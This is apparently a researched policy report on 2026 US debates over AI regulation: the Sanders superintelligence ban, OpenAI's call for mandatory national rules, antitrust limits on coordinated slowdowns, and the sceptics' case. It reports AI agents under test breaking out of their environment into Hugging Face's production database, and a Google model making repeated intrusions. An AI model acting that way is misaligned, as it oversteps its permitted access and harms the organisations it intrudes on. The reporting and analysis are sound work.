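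Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

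Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree on far milder rules. The Senate adjourned a week after Sanders introduced it, and there was no public sign of a committee vote by early December. The bill will expire in January with the others, though Sanders can reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control.

### The briefing on 16 September

The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote to every senator, citing Coxon's post and saying that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue". He invited them to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September, according to Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. He had arranged for three people to speak. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Max Tegmark, a physicist at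 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Ajeya Cotra had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

Sanders and some of the experts briefed senators at the Capitol. It is unclear how many senators came, which ones, or what they asked. Sanders had invited both parties, and Cirrone (2026) called the briefing bipartisan in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, a Fox report published three days later. Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, but he had helped to persuade them, so he was not a neutral judge of how the briefing had gone. The speakers Sanders chose also leaned towards a pause, so senators would have had to hear the case against one from someone else.

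Tegmark said he wanted an "FDA for AI". The FDA must approve drugs before they are sold. A similar requirement for AI would be close to the charter system in the Sanders bill and to Cantwell's audits, and a senator could support it without supporting a permanent ban.

Sanders found an ally on the right in Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The two attended a conference on AI that week, and both complained that Washington was moving too slowly, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026). But no Republican senator publicly joined Sanders's bill.

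### Whether other countries would continue

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on and take the lead, an argument President Trump also makes. Sanders replied by citing the Cold War, telling Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan "had to sit down with Gorbachev, a communist, and work out a nuclear treaty". The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

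The comparison with Reagan supports negotiation better than it supports the bill. Under the 1987 treaty Reagan signed, the United States and the Soviet Union both destroyed missiles while inspectors from each side watched. Sanders would pause American AI development first and negotiate afterwards, which gives away something China might have made concessions to get. He could make part of the pause depend on China's agreement, but then that part might never start.

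An agreement would hold better the more likely each government thought a catastrophe was. Suppose a government values winning the race safely at +1, a mutual pause at 0 and a catastrophe at −20. If its rival has stopped, carrying on is worth (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 1 − 21*p*, where *p* is the chance that its own superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Carrying on is therefore better than pausing only if *p* is below about 4.8%. A government that believed Hubinger's 10% would want to keep the agreement even if it could cheat unnoticed, while one that put the chance at 1% would want to cheat. The −20 is invented, and a government that dreaded catastrophe more would keep the agreement at lower values of *p*. An agreement is much easier to keep if both sides fear a catastrophe, which makes Sanders's April event with Chinese scientists more useful than it may have looked.

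An American pause would still delay superintelligence if China refused to stop, because American companies lead the field, but the delay might last only until Chinese companies caught up. Supporters of a pause can fairly say that it matters little which country builds a system that kills everyone. Most opponents expect the system to be controllable, in which case it matters a great deal who controls it.

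A legal pause would bind every American developer at once, so none would lose ground to another by stopping. The companies cannot solve that problem alone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would stop too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

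### Whether a pause could be defined and verified

The bill's two bans are hard to apply because a developer cannot be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. It is also hard to test safely whether a finished system could overthrow a government. This is a serious problem because the bill carries 20-year sentences, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids. Trump added to the confusion the day before the bill was introduced, when he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

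Supporters can reply that the pause depends on computing power, which a developer can estimate in advance. Nuclear law similarly controls enriched uranium as well as bombs. But like the threshold in S.2938, a fixed limit on computing power would cover fewer dangerous models as training became more efficient. A company could also improve an existing model through many small rounds of extra training, or by giving it better tools. The law would have to specify whether to add up the computing power used in those rounds, and even then it might not cover the tools.

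Compliance would be easiest to check for the largest training runs, which need big data centres and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can find these buildings from satellite images or power records, but they cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. They would need access to the site or to records from the chips. The new department could demand that access in the United States and prosecute companies that refused, but in China it would need the government's consent. Sanders's March bill is easier to enforce because nobody can secretly build a large data centre, although it would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

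A pause could also make progress more sudden when it ended. If companies kept buying chips in the meantime, they could start much larger training runs as soon as the department let them, and safety researchers would have less time to study models of intermediate size. The department could reduce this danger by issuing charters for gradually larger models. Combining the pause with the data centre moratorium would reduce it further, at a much higher economic cost.

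Some critics dismiss talk of extinction as another form of hype for the AI industry and want politicians to concentrate on the harm AI does now. The evidence that many insiders sincerely believe their warnings weakens the charge of hype. But Congress has limited time, and a fight over superintelligence could leave less of it for problems that lawmakers know how to solve.

### Senators who asked for action without a bill

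Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, responded to the researchers' warnings by calling on Washington to wake up. His call added to the pressure on Senate leaders but included no proposal for them to vote on.

Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Select committees are usually temporary and deal with one subject. In the House, Ted Lieu had privately suggested one to Democratic leaders, and he and Bill Foster of Illinois led the push for it. The House version would have subpoena power, according to LaCasse.

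A select committee could hire technical staff, hold hearings and, if given subpoena power, make companies hand over documents. It could have pressed OpenAI for answers to questions like Hawley's. It would also bring together work that the Senate divides among Commerce, Homeland Security, Armed Services and other committees. One senior House Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but liked the idea because the committee could learn about AI "for me".

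But select committees often have no power to mark up legislation. The House committee on competition with China, created in 2023, can investigate and recommend but cannot send a bill to the floor. An AI committee with the same limits would depend on the Commerce Committee to take up its proposals. If the Senate gave it power over bills, existing committees would lose some of theirs, and some House members had already objected for that reason. A select committee also takes months to set up and longer to report, so it could become an excuse for waiting. The delay would matter much more to someone who agrees with Coxon than to someone who expects superintelligence in 2040.

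Members of the House also called for action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote on 9 September that Congress "needs to convene a special session on AI". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, Gold reported. Khanna's plan resembles the permanent half of the Sanders bill but does not include the pause.

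Democrats kept asking for action after they won the election. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reported on 25 November that leading Democrats were demanding new restrictions after Axios described safety alarms inside the AI companies. Six days earlier, Hickenlooper had suggested a ban on recursive self-improvement. His ban would be narrower than Sanders's because it would forbid only one route to superintelligence, and companies could still build more capable models by other means.

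## OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules

Most of the senators' proposals would have put new duties on OpenAI, and on 9 September 2026 the company itself asked Congress to impose some. This was the day after Coxon resigned and the same day Hawley opened his investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

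Lehane said OpenAI would press Congress for mandatory national safety rules and support state laws until Congress acted. It would also develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without the government's help, and argue for compatible international rules, including on when development should slow down or stop.

### What OpenAI wanted the law to require

Lehane wanted capability-based regulation. The main elements he listed were common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident reporting, greater national preparedness, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He gave no thresholds, deadlines or penalties.

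In a later passage about industry standards, he asked for two more specific duties. Developers would have to monitor their models for misalignment and show that they have effective safeguards. They would also have to notify another organisation promptly, in writing, when one of their models gets past that organisation's security without permission and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The second duty would apply to models still in development or testing.

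The Hugging Face breach would probably have triggered this duty, since agents being tested got into a production database. But OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and it could not have reported the intrusion before then, so the notice rule would work only if the monitoring rule also worked. A failed break-in would not count, and Google could have argued that its model's three intrusions were not material, because the model stopped each time it found that it was inside a real company. The company would also have to notify only the victim. Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

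OpenAI had asked for less in June, when it proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would have left out the unreleased prototype behind much of the breach. The September request covered some of what the June proposal omitted.

### What OpenAI said it already did

Some coverage confused OpenAI's own practices with the rules it requested. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among those rules. Lehane was describing a check that OpenAI had introduced for Astra, not requesting a legal requirement. The check applied before "broader internal deployment", meaning wider use inside the company.

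The mistake matters because such a legal requirement would be stronger than anything OpenAI requested. It would cover models that a company uses only internally and bar wider use of any model that failed. OpenAI can relax its own check at any time, and Lehane did not mention any outsider who decides whether a model has passed.

| Subject | What Lehane asked of government | What he said OpenAI did or would do |
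|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common testing and independent assessment | Alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra |
| Monitoring | A duty to monitor for misalignment and show that safeguards work | Monitoring of Astra's full activity, including its written reasoning |
| Security | Stronger cybersecurity protections | Stronger isolation of frontier research |
| Incidents | Written notice to victims, and federal reporting of other serious incidents | A reporting framework, still in development |
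| Self-improvement | Shared measures of progress | No fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe |
| Slowing down | Shared "safety bars" for slowing or stopping development | A promise to slow or stop when the risk is unacceptable |

The request for safety bars is the most far-reaching, and it brings OpenAI closer to Coxon. Governments that set and enforced such bars could stop a company from training a more capable model. But Lehane left this out of his list for Congress, and he did not explain who would decide that a developer had failed to meet a bar or who could make it stop. The Next Web described his position on self-improvement as more careful than the industry usually manages, but "still a commitment to nobody".

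OpenAI's promise to slow down has the same weakness. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had a model pause in place by late October, when twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to keep it until independent oversight existed and to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had included whistleblower protection in its June proposals, but Lehane did not mention it in September.

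### Which companies the rules would cover

Lehane wanted the rules to bind "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier would be exempt. He did not propose a test for deciding which laboratories the rules would cover, a question that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had also left open.

He did not want safety rules to restrict open-weight models. He argued that most of them compete on cost, speed and control, and that many are useful for cybersecurity. This was softer than OpenAI's message in the summer. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Trump adviser David Sacks was among their critics. Companies that sell closed models stand to gain if the government makes open-weight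 models harder to release.

The two messages are compatible if the rules depend only on capability. An open model far from the frontier would be exempt, and one at the frontier would face the same duties as a closed model. However, once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot see what they do with it, so it could not fulfill duties to monitor the model or report most incidents.

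### The reasons for acting quickly

Lehane argued that AI was advancing faster than the institutions that govern it. He cited Astra's capabilities, early evidence that AI was accelerating research, and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". AI agents could already do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks defenders have a limited time to use AI to secure important systems before powerful hacking tools become widespread. Lehane applied this idea to lawmakers, who he thought also had limited time, and wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns."

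He did not say which adjournment he meant. If he meant the break before the election, too little time remained for the request to succeed. An end-of-year deadline would also have given Congress the lame-duck session. OpenAI had published its proposals in June, when there was more time, but had then praised progress in Congress without setting a deadline.

Lehane also accepted that the first law would be imperfect. OpenAI expected to support any bill that "materially raises the safety bar", even one it would have written differently. This is a reasonable approach to an urgent problem, but it gives little indication of which compromises OpenAI would reject.

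### The June blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint dated 2 June, contains most of the detail behind the request. OpenAI wanted developers to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, protect their models from theft and hire an independent auditor every year. Much of this came from the state laws, and the main additions concerned CAISI.

Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend precautions. The developer would then publish the findings and its response.

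OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role should be to evaluate and recommend, "not to approve or block deployments". As under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company would have to take part in the evaluations but could still release a model that did badly. Eight days later, Anthropic published a competing framework that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

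OpenAI's approach avoids the delays and political misuse that a power to block releases can bring. Publishing the findings would also put pressure on a developer, since few hospitals or banks would want to buy a model after a federal agency had warned that it was dangerous. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought that if the results were alarming enough, national security officials would step in anyway and the companies would cooperate. He quoted Dean Ball, another AI policy writer, who liked the plan because a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified testing was less likely to turn into a licensing authority.

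But publicity is a poor safeguard against the worst dangers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) pointed out that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She called the mandatory evaluation "closer to 'advisory'".

Khan's other main objection is that CAISI would have a fixed period for each evaluation, and the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time. Evaluations would be most likely to lapse when companies were releasing models fastest. If CAISI kept to its average of roughly two evaluations a month and developers submitted three models a month, a third would be released without a completed evaluation. If developers submitted six, two thirds would be.

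The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the opposite fault of setting no time limit. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline. This seems better than either extreme, provided that Congress also pays for enough staff. She estimated that a House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, and thought that hiring experts and building classified facilities would strain that budget more than computing costs.

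The blueprint deals better with models that companies never release. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. They would examine powerful models in internal use, how the company monitored them, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such an assessment might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before its agents escaped. But there are few qualified assessors and no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop the measures with help from the companies being measured, so Khan wanted it to publish its methods and keep the final say over them.

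### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its strategy for getting a national law "reverse federalism". States would first pass similar laws, which together would form an unofficial national standard. Congress would then turn that standard into federal law, add the work only the federal government can do, and override state laws on the same frontier risks.

OpenAI's blueprint asked for the final step, federal preemption of state laws. Lehane did not mention preemption in September. He wrote that states should keep acting until Congress did, and he referred readers to the blueprint for details. Even then, states would keep their power over matters such as protecting children and the environment. Khan worried that Congress might override working state laws years before CAISI had the tests and assessors to replace them.

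In July, Lehane had named the parts of state law that OpenAI considered essential: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He also warned states against "mission creep" into managing significant national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better.

The four California bills that he endorsed in September went further than this:

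- SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors and requires them to register with the state.
- SB 1119 would require companion chatbots for children and teenagers to have age checks, parental controls, independent audits and protection from harmful content.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards, which makes it harder for someone to order the ingredients of a biological weapon.

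The first of these gives a state a role in technical assessment, which Lehane had wanted to leave to the federal government. He acknowledged that OpenAI would still prefer a federal system. He also wrote that the company had earlier declined to endorse some of the four bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), though The Next Web dated the signing to 8 September. OpenAI formally endorsed the bills on the day Newsom signed them, after they had passed the legislature, so its support probably did little to get them enacted. The endorsement put OpenAI at odds with the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

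The two California laws mainly regulate auditors. The state has until 1 January 2029 to set up its registry, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. Illinois will require audits a year earlier. The California laws should make auditors more trustworthy, but they will have little effect on the models that companies release in 2027.

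It is unclear what happened to the other two bills. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them, and any bill he neither signed nor vetoed would become law. On the last day he signed another set of AI measures, which the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) promoted mainly for its worker protections. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he had also told state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill on frontier models two years before.

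### The Frontier Act

OpenAI also emailed congressional offices to make its case, and Lehane attended a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. There he supported parts of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, published on 15 September, described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate for outside assessment.

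That is true only of support for a specific bill, since OpenAI had already proposed mandatory annual audits in June. The change still matters because a company can endorse a general principle for years without helping any law to pass, whereas backing a specific bill gives its sponsors an endorsement to show their colleagues. But OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, so it remained free to oppose the rest.

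Under the blueprint, the yearly audit would check whether a company followed its own safety framework and the law, so a company with a weak framework could pass. OpenAI's separate technical assessments would examine the models and safeguards themselves. A law that included the audits but not the assessments would therefore be much weaker than it sounded. Khan noted that a company would hire and pay its own auditor, and thought the government might do the work faster and more independently because there are only about five frontier developers.

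The endorsement came days before the House recessed for the election, and the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The antitrust question

OpenAI also approached members of Congress about whether AI companies could legally agree to slow down together, Abdullahi (2026) reported on 14 September in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. The question had become more urgent on 12 September, when Amodei called for leading companies to coordinate on the pace of development.

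The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because customers then get less for their money. If the leading developers agreed to hold back their best models for six months, subscribers could complain that they were paying for worse products than competition would have given them.

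A good motive may not be a legal defence for AI companies that agree to slow down together. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

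Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, and it allows competitors to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Mandatory national rules would solve much of the antitrust problem, because if Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait, they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. The problem matters mainly if companies want to slow down before Congress acts, or if Congress never acts.

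*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes AI companies' concern that working together on safety would attract regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to start helping it. Keeping that promise could raise antitrust questions.

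A lawsuit soon followed. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press story from 21 September, reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Public statements in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of a secret agreement. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim may discourage companies from talking to each other.

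Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration was hostile and called the request "moat-digging", which implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, were just as suspicious from the left and called the request "a ruse".

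The suspicion has some basis. A joint slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on the race while they kept charging for their existing models. It could also make their models safer, and an outsider would struggle to tell which motive was stronger. That is a good reason to reject a broad exemption, but not to stop companies from warning each other about dangerous behaviour in their models.

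In June, OpenAI had made a more modest request, for "legal certainty" so that developers could share information about threats, testing methods and incidents. Khan read this as a request for an antitrust exemption and thought existing law offered only a narrow precedent, for companies that exchange technical details of cyberattacks. Sharing testing methods and lessons about releases is more commercially sensitive, because companies discussing them could end up agreeing on when to release models.

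Congress may not need to pass a law for the safer kinds of cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued in March that policymakers already had the tools. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In 2020 it did so for medical suppliers that wanted to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment. But those suppliers were trying to get more goods to hospitals, while AI companies would be asking to hold products back. Customers could also still sue, even with the department's assurance. An agreement to slow AI development would need an antitrust exemption from Congress, preferably one with a time limit and government supervision.

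### The charge of self-interest

The Next Web argued that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Large laboratories already did everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would be easy for OpenAI and expensive for a smaller company.

Lehane answered that small companies would be exempt. He wrote that the rules should not entrench incumbents, and that frontier laboratories now "largely set their own rules", which concentrates more power in them than democratic standards would. This answers most of the objection, but a company about to reach the frontier would still have to start paying for compliance. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. That would matter to the smaller company, although it would probably spend far more than $20 million on the computing power to train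 a frontier model.

OpenAI also met the rules only partly, as its slow response to the Hugging Face breach showed. If Congress had attached penalties to a legal duty to monitor models and notify victims, OpenAI could have faced them for conduct like this. Making a voluntary practice compulsory also stops a company from dropping it when a competitor gets ahead.

The more serious problem is that current practice may not be good enough. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, a law that requires every company to do what the best ones do now will not produce one. The law would still be worthwhile because it would bring careless developers up to the standard of careful ones, but people who share Coxon's fears would want something stronger.

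Critics also point out that Brockman helps to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). The group campaigns against state AI rules and pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida. A critic who writes as jeanne-s puts the donations from Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compared this spending with Lehane's praise for state laws and concluded that OpenAI mainly cared about who writes the rules.

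The Next Web, which published both criticisms, also gave the best defence of OpenAI: the money is Brockman's, not the company's, and OpenAI's policy staff do support state bills in California. OpenAI can support some state laws and oppose others without contradicting itself. OpenAI had not commented on a proposal that week from Florida's attorney general, which included criminal penalties and a power to suspend AI companies from operating in the state.

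The separation is less complete than that defence suggests. An opinion article on Common Dreams says Lehane reportedly chose the two strategists who run Leading the Future. It also cites the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator, in a congressional primary as a sign that the group's campaign may be working, though the defeat does not prove that the group's money decided the race. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the three state laws OpenAI wants Congress to build on. Other legislators may hesitate to sponsor such a law if they expect OpenAI's president to fund their opponents.

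OpenAI's record on liability raises similar doubts. It wrote in June that the law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". But according to the critic jeanne-s, it supported a 2026 state bill, SB 3444, designed to protect AI companies from liability if their systems caused critical harm. OpenAI could reply that limited protection is not a blanket safe harbor. Jeanne-s says a charitable explanation for the company's lobbying is that it prefers federal rules to state rules, and international coordination to both, but adds that OpenAI has also lobbied against European rules.

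Mowshowitz liked the June blueprint and thought it could be the basis of an acceptable deal, but he wanted penalties far above the million-dollar fines in state laws. He also wanted the political groups that OpenAI's leaders support to adopt the same position. He suggested that Brockman could start by asking Leading the Future to stop opposing candidates who back the kind of state laws that OpenAI says it supports.

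## The case against new federal rules

President Trump considered the law that OpenAI requested on 9 September unnecessary. The next day, he told reporters at an airport in Texas that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He was concerned about China, and said the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not "win AI", though he thought it was ahead "by a pretty good period". Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, adds that the United States had pressed other G20 members that month to take a hands-off approach to AI.

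Trump went much further in posts on 14 September, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". According to Solender, Trump expected AI and data centres to become the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil.

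House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, was more restrained. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Two days later he said that the companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. He planned no House vote on AI safety before the recess, and the one AI measure he intended to bring up that week dealt only with data centres.

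Johnson's warning about China applied to the moratorium that Sanders and Casar were proposing, but not to most of the Senate's proposals, since Cruz, Hawley and Cantwell were not proposing one. His advice to the companies was also harder to follow than it sounded, because they could face an antitrust suit if they agreed to slow down together.

### The sceptics in the Senate

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed new rules most directly. On 16 September he blocked John Kennedy's attempt to pass by unanimous consent the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to build a kill switch. Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Kennedy said his caucus had "no appetite" to do anything.

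Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it. These two defeats are weak evidence of how many senators were opposed, because one objection was enough to stop each bill. Kennedy's remark is better evidence, since he wanted his bill to pass and had no reason to exaggerate the resistance.

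Other Republicans had doubts about new rules but did not reject them altogether. John Barrasso's main objection was about time. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax" but thought regulation should start with the industry. He told Roll Call that companies needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then turn some of their rules into law. Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

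### An unproven danger

The sceptics' most basic argument is that new rules impose definite burdens, while the catastrophe they are meant to prevent is speculative. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system or can check an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Some people open to regulation also found the warnings unconvincing. The senior House Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong thought Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

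METR's later finding that existing models posed a low risk of catastrophe supports part of this argument, but only while the models' abilities stay limited. Several of the proposed rules, such as mandatory tests and incident reports, would also help determine how dangerous the models are, so they make more sense while the danger is uncertain.

Many of the proposals do not depend on extinction being likely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a law against careless testing would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity. Dario Amodei made a more specific prediction in his essay of 12 September. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the date between March and September 2027, so sceptics will soon be able to check whether he was right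 about what agents can do.

Trump's word "hoax" goes further and implies that people are inventing the danger. His adviser David Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and the threat from open-source AI. Advocacy groups do coordinate, and some have wealthy donors. But Coxon gave up his shares to speak out, and researchers had given similar estimates in surveys years before this election.

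The answer to Trump's question about industry leaders is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, whereas a law that slows all of them costs each one much less. Sam Altman wrote that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Financial interests also affect the other side. Jensen Huang, who called the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

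Trump also argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The export controls on Anthropic's models had shown that existing powers are considerable. But the main federal hacking law mostly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and its application is unclear when an AI agent does so without anyone telling it to. Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for such attacks. Relying on a strong president also leaves safety to whoever holds the office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, before the end of the decade that Coxon was worried about.

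### The race with China

Many people who take AI risk seriously also worry about China. If advanced AI brings a large military and economic advantage, the country that leads will have a lot of power over everyone else. American rules do not bind Chinese companies, so a rule that makes American AI slightly safer could leave the world less safe if it gives the lead to a government that cares less about safety or freedom.

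The United States has a large advantage in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China, had only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares single sites, not national totals, but it fits Epoch's explanation that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The US lead in models is much smaller, as the best Chinese models were only some months behind.

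How much a rule would shrink that lead depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and China's pace does not change. A 30-day review before each release would delay every American model by a month. If developers could keep working on the next model during the review, the lead would shrink once, to five months, and stay there. A rule that slowed development by 10% would shrink the lead by 2.4 months over two years and eliminate it in five years. A complete pause would eliminate it in six months.

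The China argument is therefore strong against a unilateral pause but fairly weak against testing. Trump had already accepted a short delay in his June order, which provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Some rules could also protect the American lead. A spy who steals a finished model acquires years of research at once, so requiring developers to secure their models better would make it harder for China to catch up.

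Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. Although these rules are largely about political content and are not evidence that China is careful about catastrophic risk, they show that a country can require checks before release and still compete. Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026), published the next day, contrasted Trump's dismissal with worry in Europe and China.

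### An advantage for the largest companies

Sacks and others close to Trump feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. This fear had already stopped one plan. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The Treasury and the White House science office drafted an outline. In August, Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other technology executives phoned Trump to object, and the White House shelved the idea, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report.

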